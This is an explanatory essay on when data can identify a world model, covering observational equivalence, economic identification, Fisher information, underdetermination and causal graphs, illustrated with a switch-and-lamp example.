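# Identifying a World Model: What Data Can Settle and What Requires Experiment

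## The basic notions: environments, models and data

A world model describes an environment and predicts how it will behave, including how it will respond to actions. The idea goes back at least to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that living things carry "working models" of the physical world in their minds and use them to try out actions before taking them. Researchers in robotics, video generation and reinforcement learning (where a program learns by trial and reward) now build systems that they call world models. However, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) reports no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds the term applied to learned simulators, video generators and programs that predict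 observations and actions together.

The Shanghai team does set one requirement that matters for acting on a model: it must predict how the environment changes under intervention, as well as which observations tend to occur together. A model can predict which observations occur together and still be wrong about the effects of an intervention. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* that the number of storks in a European country predicts its birth rate reasonably well, yet bringing in more storks would not raise the birth rate. Several models can therefore fit the same observations but predict different effects for the same action. Economists call the problem of inferring the mechanism behind an observed pattern the identification problem.

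### Agents and environments

A visitor stands in a room with a wall switch and a lamp. The room is the *environment*, the system that receives an agent's actions and returns observations. An *observation* is whatever the agent's senses or sensors record at one moment, here the position of the switch and whether the lamp is lit. Observations rarely cover everything. For example, the wiring inside the wall affects what the visitor sees but is never visible. A variable that affects the observations without appearing among them is a *latent variable*. An *action* is anything the agent does to the environment, such as pressing the switch, and just watching also counts as an action.

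The *history* is the record of observations and actions so far. Zhu writes it as $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, where $o_t$ and $a_t$ are the observation and action at time $t$. A *policy* describes the agent. It is a rule that gives, for each history, the probability of each action the agent might take next. A world model describes the environment by giving the probability of each possible next observation, based on the history and a proposed action. This probability is written $p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$, where the bar means "given".

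Without the actions, that formula becomes $p(o_{t+1} \mid o_0, \dots, o_t)$, a passive forecaster. Zhu distinguishes the two models partly because they learn from different data. The passive forecaster can learn from ordinary video, but the action-conditioned model needs recordings with logged actions. A dataset's *data regime* is the set of variables it records and the actions or interventions under which it records them. A hundred photographs of the room belong to the same regime as a hundred thousand, but a log of a visitor pressing the switch belongs to a different one. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) links recovery of an environment's dynamics to how much the actions vary within a given state, so even a log of actions provides little to learn from if the visitor always does the same thing in the same situation.

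A learner considers only some of the conceivable descriptions of its environment, and the set it considers is its *model class*. The learner's conclusions are relative to that set. If the set leaves out the true model, the learner can still become confident in a wrong model in the set.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

A learner with several candidates needs a way to shift belief among them as data arrive. The standard way is Bayes' rule, which takes two numbers for each candidate. The *prior* is the probability that the learner gives to the model before seeing the data. The *likelihood* is the probability that the model gives to the data, or how strongly one should have expected exactly these data if the model were true. The learner's probability for the model after seeing the data is the *posterior*. Yudkowsky, So8res and Church (2016), in *Probability notation for Bayes' rule*, write the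 rule for two rival hypotheses as a statement about odds. For models $M_1$ and $M_2$ and data $D$ it reads:

$$\frac{P(M_1 \mid D)}{P(M_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)} \times \frac{P(D \mid M_1)}{P(D \mid M_2)}$$

In words, the posterior odds are the prior odds times the *likelihood ratio*. (Each posterior on its own is the prior times the likelihood, divided by the overall probability of the data. That divisor is the same for both models, so it cancels.)

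Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare apply this to a medical condition that one person in 15,000 has. A certain eye feature appears in 70% of people with the condition and 7% of people without it, so the likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.07 = 10. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 14,999 by 10 gives odds of about 1 to 1,500 that a patient with the feature has the condition. The condition is still improbable despite this fairly strong evidence, because it is so rare.

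The rule works the same way for more than two rival hypotheses. In the example from *Bayes’ rule, odds form*, a detective holds three murder suspects at prior odds of 20:2:1 and then learns that the weapon was a wrench. If guilty, the suspects would have used a wrench with probabilities of 60%, 90% and 30%, respectively. Multiplying term by term gives 12:1.8:0.3, which is 40:6:1. Only the relative sizes of the likelihoods matter, so if all three suspects had been equally likely to use a wrench, the odds would have stayed at 20:2:1.

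### The switch and the lamp

The visitor takes snapshots in the room that record only the switch S and the lamp L. The snapshots are independent, meaning that one gives no information about the next. The switch is on in half of them, the lamp is on in half of them, and the two agree (both on or both off) in 90%. Three models fit these data.

- **The switch model.** The switch is on half the time and drives the lamp, which matches it 90% of the time.
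- **The lamp model.** The lamp is on half the time and drives the switch, perhaps through a light sensor that trips it. The switch matches the lamp 90% of the time.
- **The timer model.** A hidden timer is on half the time. It sets the switch exactly and the lamp with 90% reliability, and neither the switch nor the lamp affects the other.

The timer is a latent variable. It is also a *confounder*, a common cause of two variables that can make them correlate when neither affects the other.

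Each model gives a probability to each of the four things a snapshot can show:

| Switch | Lamp | Switch model | Lamp model | Timer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| on | off | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| off | on | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| off | off | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.45 |

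The three columns give identical results, but each calculation starts from a different variable. In the switch model, 0.5 is the chance of the switch position. In the lamp model, it is the chance of the lamp's state. In the timer model, it is the chance of the timer's state, which the switch copies with certainty.

Because the snapshots are independent, their probabilities multiply. If $k$ snapshots out of $n$ show agreement, the likelihood of the whole series is $0.45^k \times 0.05^{\,n-k}$ under all three models. For ten snapshots with nine agreements, this is about 0.000038, and the likelihood ratio between any two models is 1. Suppose the visitor starts at odds of 2:1:1 in favour of the switch model, having met light switches before. The odds stay at 2:1:1 however many snapshots the visitor sees. Models that give the same probabilities to all the data a regime can produce are *observationally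 equivalent* under that regime.

The match between the two models does not depend on the numbers chosen. Something has to set the switch in the switch model, say a coin toss, and the lamp then copies the switch with an error one time in ten. Since the switch always shows the result of the toss, the lamp could copy the coin instead, with the same error rate, and every snapshot would stay the same. If we call the coin a timer, this is the timer model. *Causal inference via algebraic geometry* (2015) proves the general version for two variables that each take two values: every model with a direct influence between them is observationally equivalent to one in which the two are related only through common causes.

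Schölkopf and colleagues describe the same three-way ambiguity for the storks. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or something like economic development might affect both, and without further assumptions no amount of paired data can distinguish the three. They also note that the order of events may add information if the dataset records it. A film of the room might show the lamp changing a moment after the switch, which would be some evidence that the switch controls the lamp, though a timer controlling both, with a slow connection to the lamp, could produce the same film.

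### Three reasons for not knowing the right model

Sometimes the learner has too little data and needs only more of the same kind. Suppose the visitor adds a fourth candidate, in which the switch and the lamp are independent and each row of the table has probability 0.25. An agreeing snapshot multiplies the odds of the switch model against this candidate by 0.45/0.25 = 1.8, and a disagreeing one multiplies them by 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. Two agreeing snapshots multiply the odds by only 3.24, which is weak evidence. Ten snapshots with nine agreements multiply them by about 40, and a hundred with ninety agreements by about $10^{16}$.

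More snapshots do not help the visitor choose among switch, lamp and timer, because snapshots are the wrong kind of data for that choice. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, splits inference into two steps, first from the observations to their joint probability distribution (the table above, in the case of the lamp), then from that distribution to the structure that produced it. The visitor can complete the first step to any accuracy and make no progress on the second. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, concludes that larger samples sharpen the inferences researchers already make, but new kinds of inference need either new knowledge of the population or a new way of sampling it.

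Data can be of the wrong kind even when causation is not in question. Manski's first example is extrapolation, which means predicting one quantity at a value of another that never occurs in the data. Two engineers who have recorded the lamp's brightness only between 210 and 240 volts may fit identical curves over that range but expect very different brightnesses at 300 volts. More readings between 210 and 240 will not settle who is right. They can measure at 300 or argue about whose curve is more plausible.

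The dispute over smoking in the 1950s shows why the difference matters. Medical researchers had found that lung cancer patients were more often cigarette smokers than other patients were. The statistician Ronald Fisher (1957), in *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking*, replied that an association observed without an experiment leaves two other explanations open: a pre-cancerous condition might lead people to smoke, or a person's genes might incline them both to smoking and to cancer. A year later, when nineteen investigations were said to agree, Fisher (1958), in *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, called them "mere repetitions of evidence of the same kind". Smoking does cause lung cancer, but Fisher was right that repetition could not exclude his alternatives. As *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* recounts, the rejection of the genetic explanation in the 1950s depended on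 a different kind of data, the steep rise in lung cancer over a few decades. Fisher had already conceded that genes could not explain the rise, but he denied that the rise and the gap between smokers and non-smokers had to share a cause. The trend therefore weakened his alternative without strictly excluding it. Far more direct evidence about the role of genes came only in 1996, when a study of identical twins in which one smoked and the other did not found more lung cancer among the smokers.

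In the room, the visitor can change the data regime much more easily, by pressing the switch. An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, so its usual causes no longer determine it. It is written do(X = x), so do(S = on) means someone has turned the switch on by hand, whatever the lamp or the timer was doing. The three models do not all predict the same result.

A learner may also have data that determine the answer but lack the computation to extract it. Cryptographers create this situation on purpose. *New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976) proposed that two people agree on a secret key over an open line, so that an eavesdropper who hears everything would find it computationally infeasible to work out the key. With unlimited computing time, she could work it out from what she had already heard.

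A long list of candidates can still be easy to search. A panel of 20 switches and 20 lamps, with each switch driving one lamp, allows about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ different wirings, too many to test one by one. But if the switches vary independently of one another, the visitor can find the right wiring by comparing each switch with each lamp, which takes 400 comparisons. This difficulty arises when nobody knows such a shortcut. *Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard* (2012) concerns networks that record which variables depend directly on which others. It removes the shortage of data by granting the learner an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any question about which variables are independent. Learning the network is still NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every case in a manageable time as the number of variables grows, and most computer scientists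 expect that none exists. This result is about the worst case, and much of the field's work has gone into search methods that find good networks without guaranteeing the best one.

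## What it means for a model to be identifiable

Snapshots cannot separate the switch, lamp and timer models, which are observationally equivalent. A model is *identifiable* within a model class, under a data regime, if no other member of the class gives the same probabilities to the data that the regime can produce. In symbols, let $\mathcal{M}$ be the class and $P_D(M)$ the distribution that model $M$ gives to data from regime $D$. Then $M$ is identifiable if, for every $M'$ in $\mathcal{M}$,

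$$P_D(M') = P_D(M) \;\Rightarrow\; M' = M.$$

The definition grants the learner unlimited data. It asks whether someone who knew the distribution exactly would have one candidate left.

Whether a model is identifiable depends on both the class and the regime. Suppose the visitor considers only the switch model and one in which the switch and lamp are independent. Snapshots then identify the switch model. If the visitor adds the timer model back to the class, snapshots no longer identify the switch model, although nothing in the room has changed. Pressing the switch changes the regime and can restore identifiability without removing any model from the class.

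Even a randomised experiment relies on a model class. If a coin toss decides who gets a treatment, the difference between the two groups' average outcomes equals the average effect of the treatment only under further assumptions. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) lists some that researchers routinely make but that may often fail, including that nobody drops out of the study selectively and that the treated do not influence the untreated.

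The general definition of identifiability comes from Koopmans and Reiersol's *The Identification of Structural Characteristics* (1950). They call a single candidate a "structure" and a set of structures a "model", which is now called a model class. They put identifiability before all estimation and testing, because the most anyone can learn from a sample is the distribution it comes from. Similar problems had already come up separately in economics, psychology and biology, and the textbook case is still the one from economics, about markets.

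### Supply and demand

In 1915, as Lewbel recounts, the economist Philip Wright noticed that an apparent demand curve for pig iron sloped upwards, as if people bought more when the price rose. It was actually a supply curve, which the recorded prices and quantities had traced out as demand shifted.

Koopmans works through the problem with two straight lines. Take a market for wild berries and give the lines some numbers:

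$$q = 100 - 2p + u \ \text{ (demand)}, \qquad q = 10 + p + v \ \text{ (supply)}$$

Here $p$ is the price, $q$ is the quantity, and $u$ and $v$ are unrecorded shifts in demand and supply that average zero. In each period an economist sees only the price and quantity at which the lines cross.

Koopmans imagines a prankster who knows both equations. The prankster adds two-thirds of the demand equation to one-third of the supply equation and gets

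$$q = 70 - p + u', \qquad u' = \tfrac{2u + v}{3}.$$

Every recorded price and quantity satisfies this equation because it satisfies the two original equations. The new line also slopes downwards, as a demand curve should. The economist cannot tell from any amount of data whether a price rise of 1 cuts demand by 2 or by 1 without knowing something more about $u$ and $v$, such as that they are independent.

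This does not affect forecasts of next year's price in an undisturbed market, but it matters once someone changes the market. If the government makes buyers pay a tax of 12 per unit, the true equations predict average sales of 32, while the prankster's demand curve with the same supply curve predicts 34. Koopmans gives this as the reason for wanting the equations, because the old distribution is enough for prediction until the mechanism behind it changes.

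Now suppose that rainfall $r$ affects the harvest, so that supply becomes $q = 10 + p + 3r + v$. Rain does not enter the demand equation, and it is independent of $u$ and $v$. The prankster's mixture now reads $q = 70 - p + r + u'$, with rain in the demand equation, where the model class forbids it. The prankster cannot hide the rain inside the shift term either, because that term would then depend on rainfall. Solving the two true equations for price and quantity gives

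$$p = 30 - r + \tfrac{u - v}{3}, \qquad q = 40 + 2r + \tfrac{u + 2v}{3}.$$

The economist can learn both relationships from records of rain, price and quantity. An extra unit of rain lowers the price by 1 and raises the quantity by 2, so the slope of demand is $2/(-1) = -2$. Rain shifts the supply curve, and the points where it crosses the demand curve trace out demand.

The supply curve is still not identifiable. Subtracting half of the demand equation from one and a half times the supply equation gives $q = -35 + 2.5p + 4.5r + (3v - u)/2$, which is an acceptable supply equation with a different slope. To identify supply, the economist would need a variable that shifts only demand, such as buyers' income. For larger systems, Koopmans's counting rule says that an equation must leave out at least as many of the system's variables as there are other equations. This is necessary but not sufficient,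 since the variables left out must also affect the other equations. If rain had no effect on the harvest, for example, it would not help identify demand.

Identifiability can therefore depend on which candidate is true. Koopmans and Reiersol show that the distribution of the data determines whether the true candidate is one of the identifiable ones, so the economist can test this by checking whether rain affects the price. The economist cannot use the same records to test whether rain affects demand directly, perhaps by keeping buyers at home. If it does, the ratio of $-2$ is no longer the slope of demand, so the economist has to assume that it does not. Koopmans and Reiersol warn researchers against adopting such an assumption just because it makes the quantity they care about identifiable. It should come from prior knowledge of the subject and perhaps from considerations of simplicity.

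### When exact recovery is too much to ask

*A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) defines two standards of identifiability for a class of world models. Under *strong identifiability*, any two models in the class that give the same distribution of data must be equal. Under *identifiability up to equivalence*, such models need only be equivalent, meaning that they differ only in ways that preserve what the model means.

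Kori and Russo give the example of a robot that pushes a red block and a blue block around a table. Suppose its world model keeps a numbered slot for each object. One model may put the red block in slot 1, and another may put the blue block there. If each model also numbers its actions to match its slots, the two make the same predictions and lead to the same decisions. Strong identifiability would require the data to determine which numbering is right, but neither is, so Kori and Russo call the strong form "rarely the right target". The units and zero point of a learned coordinate are similarly arbitrary.

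However, an equivalence that is harmless for one purpose may be harmful for another. Kori and Russo also give the example of causal graphs (diagrams of which variables affect which). Passive data can only narrow the possibilities to a group of graphs, and graphs in the same group may imply different effects for the same action. Kori and Russo advise asking for the weakest equivalence that still preserves the prediction or decision the model is for. The relabelling must also be the same in every part of the model. If the part that represents objects swaps the two blocks and the part that represents actions does not, a plan to push the red block will push the blue one. Kori and Russo are proposing definitions, and they leave the full formal treatment, the algorithms and the experiments to later work.

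A very small model shows the same dependence on purpose. Let a sensor's reading be

$$y = abx + \text{noise},$$

where $x$ is the light that falls on it, $a$ is the fraction that its filter lets through and $b$ is the gain of its amplifier. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 4$ the average reading is $2x$, and with $a = 0.25$ and $b = 8$ it is also $2x$. The product $ab$ is identifiable, but $a$ and $b$ are not. Someone who only wants to predict readings needs nothing more. Someone who plans to install a new amplifier with a gain of 10 does, because the first pair predicts readings of $5x$ and the second predicts $2.5x$.

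Data can also narrow a quantity to a range without fixing its value, in which case the quantity is *set identified*. Suppose a lamp's brightness rises in a straight line with its voltage, and an engineer measures each with a meter that adds random error of unknown size. Over many readings, each meter's readings have a variance of 4, and their covariance (the extent to which they vary together) is 2. If all the error were in the light meter, the slope of the line would be $2/4 = 0.5$. If all of it were in the voltmeter, the slope would be $4/2 = 2$. Other divisions of the error give slopes in between. With more readings, the engineer can estimate the ends of this range more precisely, but the range does not narrow.

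The range depends on the assumptions that the two meters' errors are independent and that the errors and the true voltages all follow normal distributions (bell curves). Koopmans and Reiersol study the case in which the two errors may be correlated. The data are then compatible with any slope if the true voltages are normally distributed, but the slope is identifiable if they are not. Normal errors are symmetric, so any lopsidedness in the readings must come from the voltages. If the voltages are lopsided, the slope is $E[\tilde{x}^2\tilde{y}]/E[\tilde{x}^3]$, where $\tilde{x}$ and $\tilde{y}$ are the voltmeter and light-meter readings minus their averages and $E$ means the long-run average.

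### Local identification and Fisher information

A parameter value is *locally identifiable* if no other value close to it gives the same distribution of data. In the model $y = a^2x + \text{noise}$, the values $a = 3$ and $a = -3$ are observationally equivalent, but no other value near 3 is equivalent to it. A learner who already knows the sign of $a$ can find its value.

There is a standard test for this property. *Fisher information* measures how sensitive the probabilities of the data are to a small change in the parameters. For a model with parameters $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$ it is a matrix with entries

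$$I_{ij}(\theta) = E\!\left[\frac{\partial \ln p(y \mid \theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\,\frac{\partial \ln p(y \mid \theta)}{\partial \theta_j}\right].$$

If some combination of small parameter changes leaves the probabilities unchanged, the matrix is *singular*, meaning that its determinant is zero and its rank (the number of independent rows) is less than the number of parameters. *Identification in Parametric Models* (Rothenberg, 1971) showed that, under weak regularity conditions, the parameters are locally identifiable if and only if the matrix is nonsingular.

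For the sensor, with normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the matrix is

$$I(a,b) = \frac{E[x^2]}{\sigma^2}\begin{pmatrix} b^2 & ab \\ ab & a^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The determinant of the bracketed part is $a^2b^2 - (ab)^2 = 0$. There are two parameters but the rank is only 1, so $a$ and $b$ are not even locally identifiable. The matrix also shows that raising $a$ by a small percentage and lowering $b$ by the same percentage has, to first order, no effect on the data.

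The theorem's regularity conditions require the rank to stay the same for all nearby parameter values. In $y = a^2x + \text{noise}$, the information is $4a^2E[x^2]/\sigma^2$, which is zero at $a = 0$ and positive everywhere else. The value $a = 0$ is identifiable, because every other value of $a$ gives a different slope. The zero information does not show otherwise, because the rank changes at $a = 0$ and the theorem does not apply there.

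### From perfect data to real data

All of this assumes that we know the distribution perfectly. Engineers and biologists call identifiability under that assumption, with unlimited noise-free data, *structural identifiability*. The term comes from *On Structural Identifiability* (1970), a paper about how far measurements of a system's inputs and outputs can reveal its internal structure and which experiments would determine that structure uniquely. It deals especially with compartmental models, which can describe a body, for example, as connected tanks with a substance flowing between them. *Practical identifiability* means that a finite set of noisy measurements can determine the parameters closely enough to be useful.

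The rate at which a drug leaves the bloodstream can be identifiable in principle but not in practice. Suppose the drug's concentration falls as $e^{-kt}$, where $t$ is the time in minutes and the true rate $k$ is 0.01. Perfect measurements at two different times would determine $k$. But if the samples are taken five minutes apart and the instrument has an error of about 5%, they can barely distinguish a $k$ of 0.01 from 0.02 or zero, because the concentration would fall by about 5%, 10% and 0% respectively. After 100 minutes, the fractions remaining would be 37%, 14% and 100%, which the same instrument can easily tell apart. A better-timed sample can therefore identify a parameter that is only practically unidentifiable, whereas no choice of light levels would identify $a$ and $b$ in the sensor.

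Some writers use "non-identifiability" to cover a shortage of data as well. Takahashi (2026), in *Why Conclusions Diverge from the Same Observations*, applies the term to people who reach different conclusions from the same documents, and counts finite data among the causes. In the strict sense, a disagreement that more documents of the same kind would settle is not non-identifiability.

Identifiability also does not guarantee that there is a way to learn the model. An *estimator* is a rule that turns data into a guess, and it is consistent if its guesses converge to the true value as the data accumulate. Dufour and Hsiao (2006), in *Identification*, point out that no consistent estimator exists for an unidentified parameter, and that in some pathological cases an identified model lacks one too. Koopmans and Reiersol mention a limit on testing. If the data identify a slope, they also identify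 whether it is a rational number, but no finite sample can test this because any margin of error around the estimate contains both rational and irrational numbers.

Even where a consistent estimator exists, it may take too long to compute, as the eavesdropper on a Diffie–Hellman key exchange would find.

### Does evidence always underdetermine theory?

Philosophers of science call a broader version of this problem the *underdetermination* of theory by evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* distinguishes a holist form, which concerns groups of hypotheses, from a contrastive form, which concerns rival theories.

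The holist form of underdetermination goes back to the physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued that experiments test hypotheses only in groups. If a lamp is dimmer than an engineer's curve predicts, the curve may be wrong, but so may the voltmeter. Koopmans describes the same difficulty in economics, where researchers can often test one assumption of a model only by taking the others for granted, and have some choice about which ones. The philosopher W. V. Quine went further and claimed, as Laudan reports in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, that a scientist can hold on to any theory "come what may". An engineer who blames the voltmeter adds a candidate to the model class, the one with the old curve and a faulty meter. But that candidate makes its own predictions, which a reading from a second voltmeter may refute.

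The contrastive form starts from the fact that more than one theory fits any finite set of data. Many curves pass through the same ten points, but most of them will miss the eleventh. To show that the problem is permanent, the argument needs the much stronger premise that every theory has a rival that agrees with it about all possible observations, including the results of every experiment anyone could perform. It also needs the premise that no evidence can favour either of two theories that agree in this way.

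Laudan and Leplin (1991), in *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination*, dispute both the premise and the further step. Against the premise, they argue that what scientists can observe changes as instruments improve, and that the background assumptions used to derive predictions also change, so a judgment that two theories are equivalent holds only for the science of its day. Against the further step, they argue that evidence can support a theory without being one of its consequences, for example by supporting a more general theory that implies it. The stork theory can match every count of storks and births, but people reject it because of what they know about reproduction, which they didn't learn from counting storks.

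One reply is that the first argument shows only that an equivalence might break, and some equivalences look permanent. Newton's laws predict the same relative motions whether the whole universe is at rest or drifting at a constant speed, so according to those laws no mechanical experiment could measure the drift. Dropping absolute speed from the theory would turn the rivals into one theory, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* caution that nothing guarantees such a reformulation in every case.

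In *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, Worrall doubts that permanent equivalence would matter much. He argues that two theories that share every observational consequence must also agree on many claims about what lies behind the observations. Kori and Russo treat the two block numberings in a similar way. Worrall's view is reasonable when the regime includes every possible experiment, but it doesn't apply to the switch and timer models, which agree only about snapshots.

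The general thesis that every theory has a rival no evidence could rule out remains unproven. The results about berries and sensors are theorems, but each holds only for a stated class and regime.

### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman devised an example in which the data can in principle settle the question but never do so at any finite time. Something is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and finds it green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green and, if the date lies in the future, also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the record equally well but predict different colours for the first emerald examined after the date.

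The emeralds are numbered in the order they are examined. The class contains the green hypothesis and, for every number $i$, a grue hypothesis that emeralds are green before number $i$ and blue from number $i$ onwards. Each member of this class is identifiable, because an endless series of emeralds would single out the true one. Every grue hypothesis differs from the green one starting at its emerald $i$. But after any finite run of green emeralds, infinitely many grue hypotheses still fit the data, and they differ on when the first blue emerald will appear.

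To predict the color of the next emerald, a learner needs either a restricted class of hypotheses or a prior, in addition to the data. If the class allows a change to blue only within the first 100 emeralds, then 100 green ones establish that the rest will be green too. With a prior, the learner might instead give the green hypothesis a probability of 1/2 and divide the other half among the grue hypotheses, with 1/4 for blue from the first emerald, 1/8 for blue from the second, and so on. Ten green emeralds then eliminate the first ten grue hypotheses, and the odds for green against all the remaining ones become 1,024 to 1.

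The emeralds account for only part of that result. The odds of "all green" against "blue from the thousandth emerald" are $2^{1000}$ to 1 at the start and the same after 999 green emeralds, since both hypotheses imply that those emeralds are green. A learner who had started with most of the probability on that grue hypothesis would confidently expect the thousandth emerald to be blue.

Goodman argued that the natural reason for favouring green, that it involves no change of colour, depends on the language we use. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would describe ordinary green emeralds as grue before the date and bleen after it, and would think the green hypothesis was the one that involved a change. Goodman proposed favouring the words that people have already used in successful predictions. Observations of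 emeralds do not provide that information either.

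## Causal structure: what observation leaves open and intervention settles

The switch, lamp and timer models make the same predictions for every snapshot, but not for what happens when the visitor takes over the switch. Suppose the visitor turns it on by hand at randomly chosen moments. The switch model predicts that the lamp will be lit with probability 0.9. The lamp model predicts 0.5, because the switch has no effect on the lamp there, and the lamp is on half the time anyway. The timer model also predicts 0.5, because the visitor overrides the timer's control of the switch but the timer still controls the lamp.

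If the lamp is lit after nine of ten such presses, the odds of the switch model against either rival rise by a factor of $1.8^9 \times 0.2$, or about 40. The visitor's odds, which no number of snapshots could change, go from 2:1:1 to about 79:1:1.

If the lamp is lit after only about half of the presses, the lamp and timer models still fit the observations equally well. To tell them apart, the visitor has to intervene on the lamp, for example by wiring it to a battery. The lamp model predicts that the switch will then be on with probability 0.9, and the timer model predicts 0.5.

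| Probability | Switch model | Lamp model | Timer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on, when the switch happens to be on | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Lamp on, under do(S = on) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Switch on, under do(L = on) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The visitor can use the snapshots to bound the probability that the lamp is lit under do(S = on). Half the time the switch is already on, and turning it on by hand changes nothing. The lamp is lit in 90% of those moments, which contributes 0.45 to the probability. In the other half the switch is off, and the snapshots don't show whether the lamp would have been lit with the switch on. It might have been lit in all of those moments or in none, so the probability is set identified, with bounds of 0.45 and 0.95.

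### Graphs that imply the same independences

With three or more variables, passive data can reveal some causal directions. The usual tool is a *causal graph*, which has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. If no path of arrows leads back to its starting point, the graph is a *directed acyclic graph*, or DAG. Here the variables are given; a learner that receives only camera images would first have to reconstruct them.

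A *structural causal model* gives each variable in the graph a function that computes it from its direct causes and from unrecorded background factors. The model also specifies a probability distribution for those factors. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x, which deletes every arrow into X and leaves the other functions unchanged.

Suppose the room has a second switch. The two switches and the lamp could form any of these graphs:

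- **Chain**, $S_1 \to L \to S_2$: the first switch drives the lamp, and the lamp trips the second switch through a light sensor.
- **Fork**, $S_1 \leftarrow L \to S_2$: the lamp trips both switches.
- **Collider**, $S_1 \to L \leftarrow S_2$: both switches work the lamp.

Take a chain in which everything is on half the time, the lamp matches the first switch 90% of the time and the second switch matches the lamp 80% of the time. The two switches then agree 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). But whenever the lamp is lit, the second switch is on with probability 0.8, whatever the position of the first. The switches are independent *conditional on* the lamp. A fork can produce exactly the same data, because by the rules of probability

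$$P(s_1)\,P(l \mid s_1)\,P(s_2 \mid l) = P(l)\,P(s_1 \mid l)\,P(s_2 \mid l).$$

The left side builds up the data in the order of the chain, and the right side in the order of the fork. The two sides are equal for any choice of numbers.

A collider behaves in the opposite way. Suppose two coin tosses set the switches, and the lamp is lit if either switch is on. The switches are independent. But when the lamp is lit, the second switch must be on if the first is off, and is on only half the time if the first is on. Conditioning on the lamp therefore makes the switches dependent, which cannot happen in a chain or fork through the lamp.

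DAGs that imply the same independences are *Markov equivalent*. Two DAGs are Markov equivalent if and only if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only those whose two causes have no arrow between them. Hu, Li and Vetta state this general rule in *Randomized Experimental Design for Causal Graph Discovery* and credit it to Verma and Pearl and to Frydenberg.

Three variables allow 25 DAGs. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2004), in *N−1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables*, sort them into 11 equivalence classes. Only four graphs are alone in their class: the three colliders and the graph with no arrows. The six graphs that link all three pairs share one class, so passive data from any of them cannot determine the direction of any arrow.

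A collider can also fix the direction of arrows further along. Suppose the room where two switches work the lamp also has a light meter. If the arrow between lamp and meter pointed towards the lamp, the meter would be another independent cause of the light, and its readings would not vary with the switches. They do vary, so the arrow points towards the meter, and passive data are enough to determine the whole graph.

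These inferences need two assumptions linking graphs to data. The *Markov assumption* is that a variable is independent of everything it does not affect, given its direct causes. The *faithfulness assumption* is that the data contain no independences except those the graph implies. A good thermostat violates faithfulness. The heater warms the house, but it runs hardest in cold weather, and its heat offsets the cold so well that indoor temperature hardly varies with the heater's output. A learner that assumed faithfulness would conclude that the heater does not warm the house.

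Records can also mislead because of how they were selected, a problem called *selection bias*. If someone photographs the room only when the lamp is lit, two switches set by independent coin tosses will look related.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three layers. Observational questions are about what to expect on seeing something, interventional questions are about what would happen if someone did something, and counterfactual questions are about what would have happened if someone had acted differently on a past occasion. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that answers at one layer almost never determine all the answers at a higher one.

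The interventional layer of the true structural causal model *collapses* into the observational layer if every model of the same variables with the same observational probabilities also has the same interventional probabilities. Likewise, the counterfactual layer collapses into the interventional layer if every model of the same variables with the same interventional probabilities also has the same counterfactual probabilities. The *causal hierarchy theorem* is that the set of models in which any collapse occurs has measure zero.

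Here, "almost never" means that the collapsing models have measure zero in a space of models. Each model is a point whose coordinates encode the probabilities of counterfactual statements under that model, so models that agree on all of these probabilities are the same point. The collapsing models take up no volume in this space, just as a line takes up no area in a square. A model drawn at random from any distribution that spreads its probability smoothly over the space has zero chance of being a collapsing one.

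Such models still exist. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which a coin toss sets X and Y always copies X exactly. Experiments on X and Y then settle every counterfactual question about them. Many engineered devices come close to this, and the theorem does not imply that real mechanisms follow a smooth distribution. For the switch and the lamp, however, no such exception exists when moving from observation to intervention. The range from 0.45 to 0.95 came from an unrestricted class of models, and a similar range remains whenever the switch is sometimes off. If the switch is never off, observation places no limits on what the effect of turning it off could be.

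The step from intervention to counterfactual is easiest to see with a switch that seems to do nothing. Suppose the lamp is lit half the time under do(S = on) and half the time under do(S = off). The switch may be disconnected, or a hidden relay may reverse the wiring half the time, so that the switch always matters but its effect is unpredictable. Now suppose the visitor has just turned the switch on and the lamp is lit. Had the visitor left the switch off, the lamp would have been dark if there is a relay, but still lit if the switch is disconnected. No experiment can check this, because nobody can both press the switch and leave it alone at the same moment.

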